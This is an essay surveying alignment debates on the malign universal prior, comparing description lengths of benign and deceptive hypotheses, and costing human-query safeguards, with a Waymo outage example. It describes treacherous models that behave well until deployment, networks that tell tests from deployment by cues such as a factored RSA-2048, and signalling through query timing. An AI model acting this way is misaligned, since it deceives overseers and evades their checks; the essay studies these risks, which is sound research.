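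The first explanation has to define an important, exploitable system. The second instead has to describe beings who would decide to broadcast the record of such a system and put resources into a project that may be futile and whose results they can never check. Cohen and Hutter claim that the first is much simpler. They add that if the second were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

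The first explanation is benign because nothing in it plans to deviate. It raises the benign weight, and the pointer no longer affects the comparison. The malign program can still be shorter if "important" takes many bits to define directly but evolution in a simple universe produces beings who understand it anyway.

Cohen had already given rough estimates of this in his exchange with Christiano under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. His ranges are 50% intervals for what he would estimate after an hour's thought.

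| Part of the description | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before they do | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which signals it will print | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data from important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign total** | **96** | |
| **Benign program that looks for important decisions directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

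These figures leave out an overhead that both programs share. They give a gap of −66 bits, so the malign hypotheses would have about 10^-20 of the weight of the benign ones. Cohen later lowered the third item to 25, which raises the gap to −51 bits.

The third item rests on Cohen's view that the beings can't see what the program prints. Its output doesn't affect their universe, so they have no evidence about which events it records. In one example, the program has 80 printing instructions, each of which can print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano agreed that the beings have to guess, but pointed out that the benign program also needs an unlikely printing rule. He thought a rule was far less likely to read one particular camera on Earth than to read something the beings can control. The beings can also ignore the many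 rules that print nothing useful, and prepare for several of the others at once.

Christiano also thought Cohen should replace the first three items with a single program that scans many universes for anything that looks like a deliberate message. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits. His first guess was that looking for messages and looking for important decisions would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If looking for messages takes that many fewer bits, and the beings' two decisions still take 20, the gap is between −12 and −5 bits. But Christiano argued that a program that looks for deliberate messages mostly finds beings who have already decided to send them. Removing the 15 bits for that decision brings the gap to between 3 and 10 bits.

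The estimates are rough enough that a single disputed item reverses the result. Christiano, however, called the comparison "a blow-out" in the beings' favour. Nobody in the exchange wrote either program, and 30 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, which is little space to define an important decision, even with the shared overhead left out.

### When to intervene

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains why he stopped rejecting the argument outright. He had thought that the beings would have to specify our planet just as the benign program does. He now thinks they can skip most of that specification because they care only about places where someone makes decisions. A program that contains only the laws of physics might predict data from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, and it needs extra bits to rule these out.

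Even so, Wyeth doubts that this shortens the malign program by much more than specifying the beings' laws lengthens it. If those laws lead to intelligent life throughout a universe, they also provide a short way to describe intelligence, which the benign program could use to find decision-makers in our universe. He concludes that the malign hypotheses have no drastic advantage at the start.

These hypotheses also lose weight over time because a complete hypothesis has to specify when the beings intervene. Xu's point that the program needs no instruction to switch holds if the beings make one choice that follows from their laws. But if they run many simulations of the office and intervene at a different moment in each, the hypothesis has to specify which simulation it means. As with the dated variants, only moments with short descriptions add little to the hypothesis's length, and these become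 rare over a long run. The learner should therefore assign a high probability to no intervention eventually. Wyeth warns that this could take many years, and that the learner might still give intervention a non-negligible probability at important moments.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggested a way for the beings to avoid this decline. If they share our laws, they could run a trillion copies of our world at once, with hidden machines ready to interfere. After a copy has differed from the original for a while, they would stop it and start another from an untouched copy, so new malign hypotheses would keep replacing the ones that fail. Wei Dai argued that each copy has about the same weight as the original, which would put the gap at about 40 bits.

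Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Under a prior based on description length, specifying one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. Some copies may have much shorter descriptions than others, but most will not.

Wyeth adds that the beings' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. The beings must also care about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in universes like their own. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, noted that a very late date in the beings' universe might take too many bits to specify. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

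Beings with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu doubts this, since a single simple universe may outweigh the rest, and 100 equally influential ones could each decide to act with a 1% chance, so that on average only one acts. Cancelling would not help much if the learner queries a human whenever its hypotheses disagree. If some beings want the hospital's payment refused and others want it approved, the learner still has to make a query.

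### Whether the learner could run such a hypothesis

Steiner regards the problem as mostly a curiosity unless a machine can compute the full prior, because no real learner can simulate a universe. Methods that consider only programs they can run, including neural network training, give no weight to a universe they can't simulate.

A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a limit on running time would also exclude the benign program that simulates our universe. The remaining hypotheses would be faster approximations of the clerk. The bit counts above don't show how benign and malign approximations compare, because each count is for a program that runs a whole universe.

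Xu considers a milder version called the *speed prior*, which penalizes a program for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. Updating 10^185 volumes at each of 10^62 moments would add about 820 bits to the penalty. This would count heavily against beings who need most of a universe's history to evolve. But Xu also mentions Hubinger's argument that even very fast programs may be malign.

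The beings need to compute what the office's learner will do, but the learner is simulating them. Steiner solves this by having them simulate our universe only until just before someone first uses the prior. By then they know which data the learner has received, and they can write it down, followed by the continuation they want.

nostalgebraist doubts that the beings can get away with so little. The argument needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand the prior well enough to control it, and nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that such a gap exists. A commenter replied that gaps like this are very common, because the same problem nearly always has several solutions with very different costs. But that doesn't establish that there is a cheap solution to this particular problem.

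Kosoy thinks the threat doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method. In a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that it needs a learner that prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations and not just the world, and can reason about which kinds of universe produce which kinds of beings. The learner doesn't have to simulate the beings if it can work out roughly what they would want. Steiner thinks this would be hard without simulating them, because a simple universe can still produce beings with complicated desires, and the long-term effect of a string of bits is usually unclear.

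In a post that abramdemski lists in *Malign Prior Arguments*, David Matolcsi also argues that the Solomonoff version is a special case of a simpler argument, which is a form of the simulation argument. If most observers with your evidence live in simulations, you should expect to be in one, and your predictions should allow for what the simulators might do next. This argument doesn't require counting program lengths. If the learner gives every observer equal weight, a trillion simulated offices for one real office give the simulation hypothesis a 40-bit advantage, and nothing cancels it.

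A commenter on Wyeth's post who links to Matolcsi's argument objects that even if the learner is in a simulation, it can't infer anything about what the simulators want, because for any goal, there might be a simulator who has it. Wyeth replies that if only one universe has simulators, the learner can in principle predict their values. Even if several universes do, the simulators' values may have something in common. The objection is stronger against a learner that reasons about simulators in general than against one that runs a specific program, because a specific program makes definite predictions.

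### A separate allowance for the reading rule

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy first answered Christiano's worry about a ratio of 2^100 by arguing that the ratio shouldn't be large unless a malign simulation hypothesis compresses the laws of our universe very well. If it does, she argued, we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves, and the risk from AI is minor compared with our other problems. For example, the hypothesis might predict the values of physical constants, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nobody were simulating us.

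Christiano replied that the simplest program that predicts well on a given computer need not reflect how the world works. For instance, the program might reason about which aspects of reality matter for its predictions, but that would not be evidence that reality is built that way. He also saw many ways the prior a designer writes down could differ from what people believe.

Kosoy later withdrew part of her answer, saying she had confused herself. She accepted that the ratio could be large even if the laws don't compress, because a malign hypothesis can explain why the learner is in a position worth attacking, which makes the reading rule much shorter.

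She then proposed a prior designed to remove that advantage. It generates a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior to supply the laws.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution with a very high average.
3. Build a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Give it n states, and choose its transitions at random.
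4. Pass the program's output through the automaton.

The program can be short and very slow, as the laws of physics may be. The automaton runs quickly but can be very complicated, as a rule for reading a disk may be. Kosoy argued that a malign hypothesis gains nothing from a simple reading rule, because every hypothesis already includes a large automaton. She thought it should be possible to prove that, under this prior, two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions.

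Christiano had tried something similar and found a loophole. A universe could run every possible computation, and the reading rule could use its free allowance to pick out a particular one. Kosoy replied that using the allowance this way still carries a penalty, because the automaton is random. Picking out a program of k bits requires about k specific states, and a random automaton with m states contains them with a probability of about m^-k. For 100 bits and a million states, that is 10^-600, while the program itself would have a weight of about 10^-30. Hiding the program in the reading rule therefore carries a penalty of about 2,000 bits instead of 100.

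However, the same formula raises a doubt about the proposal. With a million states, each state that has to be right adds about 20 bits to a hypothesis's complexity. If reading a disk takes 50 specific states and reading the beings' signal takes 10, the malign hypothesis is still about 800 bits simpler. Kosoy's proposal, which she offered only as a sketch, would need a proof that this doesn't happen.

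Christiano worried more broadly that the reading rule is just one of several flaws. The choice of programming language could favour the beings, as could their focus on important decisions. He expected an attacker to find some gap to exploit unless the designer got everything right. Kosoy was more hopeful, because she thought most flaws would affect the weights of benign and malign hypotheses alike. Christiano preferred a learner that could recognise such considerations as well as the beings can. If the beings focus more on important decisions, for example, the learner should too.

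He did accept that the prior only has to be good enough to keep the malign ratio manageable. In a later exchange, Kosoy suggested dropping reading rules and using hypotheses that describe the world itself instead of the learner's observations. The malign hypotheses would then lose their astronomical advantage, and a learner that acts only when highly confident could handle the rest. Christiano answered that a confidence threshold stops working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the benign description has to come within 30 bits of the malign one. He didn't think removing the reading rules would be enough. Kosoy asked what else a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not.

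## A trained network with a trillion parameters

Most learners in use today are neural networks, large formulas whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on the data, a method called gradient descent. Nobody writes down a prior, but training still finds some networks more easily than others. The malign ratio depends on how much more easily training finds malign networks than benign ones with an equally good record.

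### A hundred bits in a trillion

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued for a large gap, starting from the size of the models. If a model is a trillion bits long, he wrote, it would not be very surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in 10^10. He added that it would be "actively surprising" if the shortest models of the two kinds came within 0.0000001% of each other in length. That percentage is 1,000 bits, ten times his first figure, but the discrepancy hardly affects the argument.

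| Difference in length, as a share of a trillion bits | Bit gap | Malign ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.00000001% | 100 | about 10^30 |
| 0.0000001% | 1,000 | about 10^301 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | a number with 30 million digits |

This is the background to Christiano's "significant probability" that the ratio is 2^100 or more. He didn't say how large a probability he meant. He believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI risk, held the same view.

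At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 16 trillion bits, and 100 bits would hold only about six of them. But the size of the file overstates the length of the hypothesis, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Another way to assign a behaviour a prior weight is to use the share of all possible settings that produce it. Suppose the benign settings form a region with the same shape as the malign one but slightly narrower in each of the trillion directions. A difference of seven parts in 100 billion in each direction is enough to make the benign region 2^100 times smaller.

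The same arithmetic would give a gap of −100 bits if the malign region were the narrower one. The arithmetic shows only that a gap close to zero would be a coincidence, unless something ties the two lengths together. Cohen said he had been treating the difference as normally distributed noise in the number of bits, not as a percentage. Neither of them estimated the spread, which strongly affects the chance of a large gap. If the gap has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 bits, the chance that it exceeds 100 is less than one in a million. With a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, that chance is 46%, the chance of a gap between 0 and 100 is only 4%, and the chance of a negative gap is 50%.

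Christiano allowed that one thing, a very strong separation between skills and values, could keep the lengths of the benign and malign networks close. If a network stores its knowledge and its goals separately, a benign and a malign network can share almost all of their trillion bits, and the gap in length then depends on the small part that differs.

### Which of the two is shorter

Cohen's best guess was that the gap is negative. A treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when and how to deviate. The predicting part is a complete model by itself, so he thought it must be simpler than the whole. If computing when and how to deviate takes 50 bits, the gap is −50 bits, and the treacherous model has about 10^-15 times the benign model's weight.

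Christiano replied that a program can generate a component longer than itself. A table of the first billion digits of pi takes up hundreds of megabytes, but a program that computes the table and then looks up a digit fits on a page. Similarly, a full simulation of a human might be very long, but a shorter program could generate and run it. Christiano was sure that such a program exists, because humans are compressible. A malign model could therefore use a general ability to reason to work out the clerk's habits while it runs, without containing a ready-made account of the clerk.

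The obvious answer is to take whatever reasoning the malign model uses to compress the clerk and make that the benign model. Christiano said that this step was the difficult part and that he spent most of his time on it. If it always worked, the simplest model that fits the data would be safe, and nobody would need a rule for asking humans. Cohen agreed that this followed. He thought the simplest model probably was safe, and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

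Demski later objected to any claim that a malign hypothesis must be more complex because it contains a model of the world plus something extra. He said that nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound on its complexity, and that a proof would remove the original problem. Cohen answered that some arguments might establish it, though he wasn't certain of them. Christiano thought the claim was clearly wrong in the limit, where very simple physics can give rise to agents, and probably wrong for smaller models too. But he said that someone should examine the case of smaller models more seriously.

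Hubinger used a different argument to conclude that the gap is positive. Kosoy had argued that if a trained system produces a malign prediction, the knowledge needed for an honest one must exist inside it, so a training method that can find the malign prediction should also be able to find the honest one. Hubinger answered that the parameters may contain only "think up good strategies for achieving X, then do those". In that case, the deception appears only when the network runs, and there is no honest part to copy out.

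At Kosoy's request, he wrote down a toy model. Two networks choose their actions in the same way, by searching for the action with the highest expected value, and differ only in the goal they use to measure value. Writing K for the length of the shortest description, the difference between the networks is

K(aligned network) − K(deceptive network) ≈ K(aligned goal) − K(deceptive goal).

The aligned network has to encode the whole intended goal, which may be complicated, while the deceptive one can have almost any goal, because it will behave well in training whatever that goal is.

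The phrase "almost any goal" matters because the malign ratio adds up all the malign hypotheses. Suppose that one goal in a thousand, weighted by the prior, would lead a network to deceive its trainers. The malign mass is then about 2^-10 of the weight of the shared search machinery, even if no single deceptive goal is especially simple. The gap is K(aligned goal) − 10. If the intended goal takes 110 bits to describe, or about 14 characters of ordinary text, the gap is 100 bits.

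However, if the shared machinery already contains a detailed model of the clerk, the description of the aligned goal might only need to point to it. Picking out one concept among a million takes 20 bits, which would reduce the gap to 10 bits. So even in the toy model, the gap could be anywhere from a few bits to thousands, depending on how easily the description can refer to what the network has already learned.

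The toy model also compares two planners, whereas the benign hypothesis in Cohen's theorem only has to predict the clerk. A hypothesis that predicts without planning could leave out the search machinery, which would favour the benign hypothesis. Cohen and Christiano left open whether such a hypothesis would be shorter overall.

### One network instead of a list

The theorems describe a learner that keeps every hypothesis and updates the weight of each. Training a network produces one hypothesis and discards the others the search passed through. Hubinger compared training to picking the single most probable hypothesis, and pointed out that a local search finds only the easiest network to reach that behaves well. If that network is malign, the existence of a benign one elsewhere among the possible parameter settings does little to help.

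Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starts as a rough substitute for the top set. If each run were an independent draw from the benign and malign hypotheses, the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one benign network would be about 4.6 times the malign ratio:

| Bit gap | Training runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 4,700 |
| 20 | about 4.8 million |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^30 |

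Real training runs are unlikely to be independent. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger said there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike. He added that large networks vary little between runs and will probably vary even less as they grow. Extra runs may therefore add little protection against a shared error.

Cohen doubted that a purely local search would produce a generally intelligent predictor. He argued that even understanding what someone means in conversation requires considering several hypotheses at once, so a capable system must consider many different models somewhere. Hubinger answered that only the network needs this ability, not the search that finds it, just as evolution produced scientists without doing science itself.

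Demski expected that a consensus of networks would need to be enormous. Training and running N networks takes N times as much compute as one, and N has to be large enough to include a benign network that never falls far behind the malign ones. He illustrated why N must be so large with a person called Sally, who has many unrelated opinions about things like flowers, butter and salt. No hypothesis will be right about them all. Suppose a benign hypothesis, Ted, happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, Ted loses so much weight that it drops out of the top 100. The remaining hypotheses may all be malign, in which case they can deviate together.

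Luck alone could give Ted or Jerry a large lead over the other. Suppose each puts 90% on one answer to every new question about Sally, and each is right half the time, independently of the other. Whenever they disagree, the one who is right gains a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits, over the other. After 100 questions, the typical lead is about 22 bits, a factor of more than five million. After 10,000 questions, it is about 224 bits. The typical lead grows with the square root of the number of questions, so no top set of fixed size is certain to keep Ted.

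Cohen's theorem avoids this by assuming realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses has exactly the right probabilities. Such a hypothesis seldom falls far behind. Without that assumption, Cohen replied, bad luck should affect malign and benign hypotheses equally. For every malign hypothesis that is right about butter, there should be a benign one that is too, so the relative weight of the two kinds still decides the outcome. A good learner can also generate new hypotheses as it learns, and it should be easy to combine Ted's knowledge of flowers with Jerry's knowledge of butter.

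This is a good answer for a learner that searches through all reasonable hypotheses. It is weaker for a hundred trained networks, because they may not include the benign version that is right about butter. Cohen said he had no method of generating hypotheses that would reliably include it. He did not recommend training a network from 10^100 starting points, which he doubted would help much. He hoped that one capable network already contains many models of the world, and that someone could find a way to extract them and check whether they agree.

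Demski asked how anyone would perform that check. He argued that saving earlier versions of the network from the same training run wouldn't work well, because the versions resemble each other and the older ones are just worse. If the final network contains a malign structure, an early form of it was probably present at the start. He said people he knew had thought hard about the approach for much more than 10 hours and concluded that it led nowhere. Cohen thought it was too soon to give up on the only theoretical solution available.

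Demski worried mainly that a malign hypothesis could control when the learner asks for help and use the timing to send signals to the outside world. Cohen replied that it could do so only once, because the human's answer would then remove it. In a run of a million steps, the timing of one query carries about 20 bits. He wrote the number 469,712 in binary and asked what harm anyone could do after receiving it.

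### Training a network to ask

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognise when it should ask. The network would practise on a large number of made-up environments, where a wrong prediction does no damage, and receive a score for each answer. Asking the human scores zero. A prediction scores

1 − (1 − c) × the largest value of (p + d)/(q + d),

where p is the probability the network gives an outcome, q is the true probability, and c and d are constants between 0 and 1. Let c be 0.1 and d be 0.001. A perfectly accurate prediction then scores 0.1. A network that gives 50% to an outcome whose true probability is 1% scores about −40. It therefore does better by asking unless it is very confident that its probabilities are right.

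Kosoy argued that testing the network in n different environments, each for as long as it has to run in deployment, should reduce its chance of failure to the order of 1/n. With a thousand environments, the chance would be about one in a thousand. This takes a very large amount of testing, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the complexity of the human.

Hubinger objected that a deceptive network would do well on every test if it could tell it was being tested. Text from the internet would reveal the year, for example, or whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. The network could wait to deviate until it learned that someone had factored it. Kosoy replied that her practice environments contain no such text. If the real world is a draw from the same prior as the practice environments, the network cannot tell them apart.

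This again relies on realizability, which Hubinger agreed was the difficulty. He doubted that a network without real-world data could compete with one that had it, so he expected any competitive system to be able to distinguish training from deployment. Kosoy thought practice on synthetic data might even make networks learn faster from small amounts of real data. The 1/n estimate holds only if she is right about the prior.

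### An assumption that dangerous predictors are rare

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July 2026 paper from the research organisation LawZero and its collaborators, argues firmly that the gap is negative. Cohen is a co-author. The predictor it describes gives probabilities for statements about the world, and a *guardrail* withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would increase the chance of a specified harm. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

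The paper sorts predictors by their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. It then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were 2^-100 and C were 2^60, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 2^-40. At that limit, dangerous predictors would have about 2^-40 times the total weight of all the others, a gap of −40 bits, whereas Christiano took seriously a gap of +100 bits.

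The inequality follows in a few lines once C is finite, but it is useful only if the product is small. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot must make 100 wrong safety judgements per user to severely harm the mental health of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000, or about 2^-66,000. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence.

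An appendix gives a more geometric version. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one component per query, and assumes that all vectors of the same length are equally likely. With a million queries, of which 100 matter for the harm, those 100 receive an average of 0.01% of the total squared error. If causing the harm takes 1%, the appendix's formula puts the share of dangerous vectors below 2^-26,000.

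These numbers depend on the mistakes having separate causes, but in Hubinger's toy model all the mistakes share one. A network with a harmful goal would make all 10,000 wrong judgements because each one serves that goal, and describing the goal might take 50 bits instead of 66,000. The paper holds that the pattern of mistakes is rare at any given loss, whatever produces it. But it acknowledges that the advantage can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which many parameter settings have the same loss. It gives structural reasons to expect a small R, but says that nobody has yet formally established this for specific cases.

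The paper makes a separate assumption about the Bayesian prior itself: under a broad prior over causal models, mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful plan should occupy a small part of the space of models. The paper doesn't specify how small, and the intended model of the world also occupies a very small part of that space, so this assumption puts no limit on the malign ratio.

The paper considers what would happen if an explanation involving a malicious agent gained most of the weight. The predictor would then predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Users could also ask the predictor for its explanations and discover the agent. This is a reasonable defence against hypotheses that describe malicious agents accurately, but it helps less against a malign hypothesis that falsely predicts that an answer is harmless. The paper excludes that case by assuming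 that the ideal reasoner's own answers are safe enough behind the guardrail. It says its theorems do not settle whether the data are sufficient for the reasoner to recognise the relevant dangers.

### What an experiment could show

The LawZero paper says that C and R can't be computed directly in practice, but it suggests a way to test claims about R. Researchers would collect predictors with nearly the same loss, from random starts and from separate training runs, and search them for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would show much less. If a million randomly chosen predictors included no dangerous ones, their share could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. That would establish a gap of −18 bits or less. Confirming a gap of −100 bits by sampling would take about 10^30 predictors.

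Learning only the sign of the gap would take far fewer training runs. With a gap of 10 bits, nearly all of 100 independent runs would produce a malign network, and with a gap of −10 bits, nearly all would produce a benign one. But the two would be hard to tell apart, because a malign network that has not yet misbehaved has the same record as a benign one.

Kosoy suggested training a second network to give the opposite answer for each prediction, then comparing how long the two networks take to train and how large their parameters become. This doesn't require recognising a malign network. In the payment office, the second network would match all of the clerk's past decisions but refuse the hospital's urgent payment. If it were almost as easy to train as the first, the learner would have a reason to ask the clerk.

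This could give a rough figure in bits. Suppose each parameter has a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1, so the squares of a trillion parameters add up to about a trillion. Increasing that sum by 139 lowers the prior density by a factor of 2^100. An experimenter would have to detect that change, which is about one part in seven billion, and also account for how many nearby settings behave the same way.

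Such a test would measure how much it takes to change one answer. The network that refuses the hospital's payment might have no goal, only an exception for one request. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about a network that works out for itself when to refuse. Measuring the gap between a deceptive network and an honest one would require one of each that perform equally well.

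## How many queries and deviations could be afforded

Nobody has measured the gap for a real system, but a designer can calculate how large a gap the available human answers would cover. If the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the malign ratio, Q answers cover a gap of up to log₂ Q bits. If it grows with the square of the ratio, as Christiano expected for an unpredictable human, Q answers cover half as many bits.

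If a company can pay for 10,000 human answers a day, it gets 3.65 million a year, enough for a gap of about 22 bits under linear scaling or 11 under squared scaling. If all eight billion people on Earth each gave 1,000 answers a day for ten years, the linear figure would rise only to about 55 bits. At a minute per answer, each person would spend nearly 17 hours a day answering.

| Supply of answers (illustrative) | Total answers | Largest gap, linear cost | Largest gap, squared cost |
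|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk, 200 a day for a year | 73,000 | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| A company, 10,000 a day for a year | 3.65 million | 22 bits | 11 bits |
| 2.5 billion a day for a year | 9.1 × 10^11 | 40 bits | 20 bits |
| Everyone on Earth, 1,000 a day for ten years | 2.9 × 10^16 | 55 bits | 27 bits |

A gap of 100 bits at the linear cost would need the last of these efforts 43 trillion times over.

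The third row uses ChatGPT's real traffic, which was about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number has probably grown, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests. Even at the 2025 rate, 10,000 human answers a day would cover one message in 250,000.

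Prices are harder to find, so I assume £30 an hour and a minute per answer. Each answer would cost 50p, and the company's 3.65 million answers would cost £1.8 million. Each extra bit doubles the cost, so a gap of 32 bits would cost about £1.9 billion, and 42 bits about £1.9 trillion.

The squared column is probably the better guide for real people. Kosoy's rule discards every hypothesis that disagrees with the clerk's answer, so a single mistake can discard the benign one. Even if people make only one mistake in 10,000 answers, a company that collects 10,000 answers a day would get about one mistake a day.

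### Totals and shares

Cohen prefers to measure the share of steps that need a query, and by that measure a large total number of queries can be tolerable if there are enough requests. He even thought that delaying malign behaviour could count as a success, if the delay is long enough and the behaviour still triggers a query when it comes.

The choice matters a great deal for a gap of 30 bits, which allows about a billion queries. In a payment office that handles 1,000 requests a day, a billion queries could take up every request for 2,900 years. In a service with 2.5 billion requests a day, they would be 0.12% of the first year's traffic. If that service has a billion users, each of them has to answer about one question. (One set of hypotheses would have to learn from everybody's answers, so the benign hypothesis would have to be right about a billion people.)

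With the same traffic and a gap of 40 bits, every request in the first year is a query in the worst case, and the share of requests that are queries falls to 10% only after 12 years. With a gap of 100 bits, the queries could last 10^18 years, so in practice the share would never fall.

Some queries may continue forever even without malign hypotheses. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that queries an expert whose answers are partly random. The *margin* of a request is the difference in probability between the expert's most likely answer and the next most likely. The bound on queries has two parts, one of which counts every request whose margin is below a chosen threshold. If the clerk is nearly undecided about 1% of requests, this part grows with the number of requests, so it only makes sense to measure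 queries as a share of requests.

The other part is divided by the square of the threshold and multiplied by the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which each can still surprise a learner that has seen all the earlier ones. Malign hypotheses that each have their own date are about as bad as possible on this measure, because every new date can bring a surprise. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

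### How close to the human's own record

A designer may also want to limit the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe to (1 + η) times the human's own chance. (This η is unrelated to the one in Li and Teng's work.) In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suggested, without proof, that this would require at least about 1/η queries. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better, but hadn't managed to rule it out.

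This floor is low by itself. An η of 1% requires about 100 queries, and 0.1% requires about 1,000. But Christiano wasn't sure whether the number of queries needed for a small η is added to the number needed for the malign ratio or multiplies it. If it is added, it makes little difference to the company with 3.65 million answers. If it multiplies, an η of 0.1% lowers the largest gap the company could handle from 22 bits to 12, and an η of one in a million lowers it to 2.

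The imitator can also need far more queries than the floor. Removing the hypothesis that predicts 51% refusals instead of 50% took 728,000 queries, and the hypothesis raised the office's refusals by 1% until it was removed. A hypothesis that predicts 50.1% raises them by only 0.1%, but removing it takes 73 million queries.

How small η needs to be depends on the use. If the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an η of 1 makes it two in a million, which most offices would accept. When Kosoy asked Christiano why he wanted such a strong bound, Christiano had in mind a scheme called HCH, in which a model of a human answers hard questions by consulting many copies of itself. With 1,000 copies and an η of 1%, the chance of a given bad outcome could rise by a factor of about 21,000 if the copies' excess risks compound. With an η of 0.1%, the factor is 2.7. Christiano therefore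 thought that N copies might need an η of 1/N.

### The cost of computation

Queries are occasional, but the computing cost that Christiano worried about, which grows with the malign ratio, applies to every request.

Suppose that running one hypothesis on one payment request costs a tenth of a penny. A gap of 9 bits means running about 500 hypotheses per request, which costs about as much as the clerk's 50p. With a gap of 22 bits, which the company's supply of human answers could just cover, computing costs about £4,200 per request, so letting the clerk handle everything would be far cheaper. If computing were a thousand times cheaper, the break-even point would rise by only 10 bits, to 19.

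Fewer hypotheses have to be run as answers eliminate them, but if the malign ones deviate one at a time, half of them will still be running after half the queries.

Kosoy hoped for a learner that considers several plausible hypotheses without running them all. She pointed out that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that somehow knows about both itself and the universe it is attacking. Christiano replied that the malign hypothesis might be reasoning about a short list, which is easier than maintaining a range of hypotheses broad enough to include the right one. Kosoy answered that the learner only has to avoid missing the true hypothesis, and that finding a hypothesis that has itself found the true one might be enough. She found this plausible but didn't know how to prove it. If it holds, the learner might need much less computation than the ratio suggests, though it would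 need the same number of queries.

### When every system asks at once

Even if there are enough people to answer a year's queries, too many can arrive in a single hour. Answering 10,000 queries a day, at one minute each, takes seven people on duty around the clock. If 1,500 systems each send a query at the same moment, those seven need more than three and a half hours to answer them all, although 1,500 is only 15% of the day's capacity.

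Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 taxis stalled. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

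Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean releasing particular cars first. Remote helpers who treat each car as a separate case may find this difficult.

The outage shows that Kosoy's fourth assumption, that asking is always safe, can fail on an ordinary day, though nothing suggests that a malign hypothesis was involved. In the theorems, many copies of one learner could share an answer, so one reply about the hospital's payment would settle that question for all of them, but the answer to a driver's question about one junction may not help the next car.

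Waymo is responding by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can proceed "more decisively". This is sensible for a taxi company, but making a learner ask less during emergencies is risky if it may contain malign hypotheses, because Cohen's patient malign models don't deviate until the operators relax the rule. Operators will be under the most pressure to relax it just after a night when thousands of queries went unanswered.

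### When errors are cheap

All these requirements come from trying to prevent every malign output, which some deployments don't need to do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting in which any small group of decisions matters little, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. People can collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

He defines this with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the final outcome if the system behaves well afterwards. The second, k, is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from the latest data. Over T decisions, the aim is a total loss of order

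ρ × k × √T

compared with a well-behaved system. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks.

Suppose that a wrong decision in the payment office costs at most £100 and the office handles 365,000 requests a year, so it could lose at most £36.5 million a year. If it retrains the learner once a day, k is 1,000 and the formula gives £60 million (taking its unspecified constant as 1). That is more than the office could lose in the first year, so the formula gives no useful limit on that year's losses. If the office retrains after every 40 requests, the formula gives £2.4 million.

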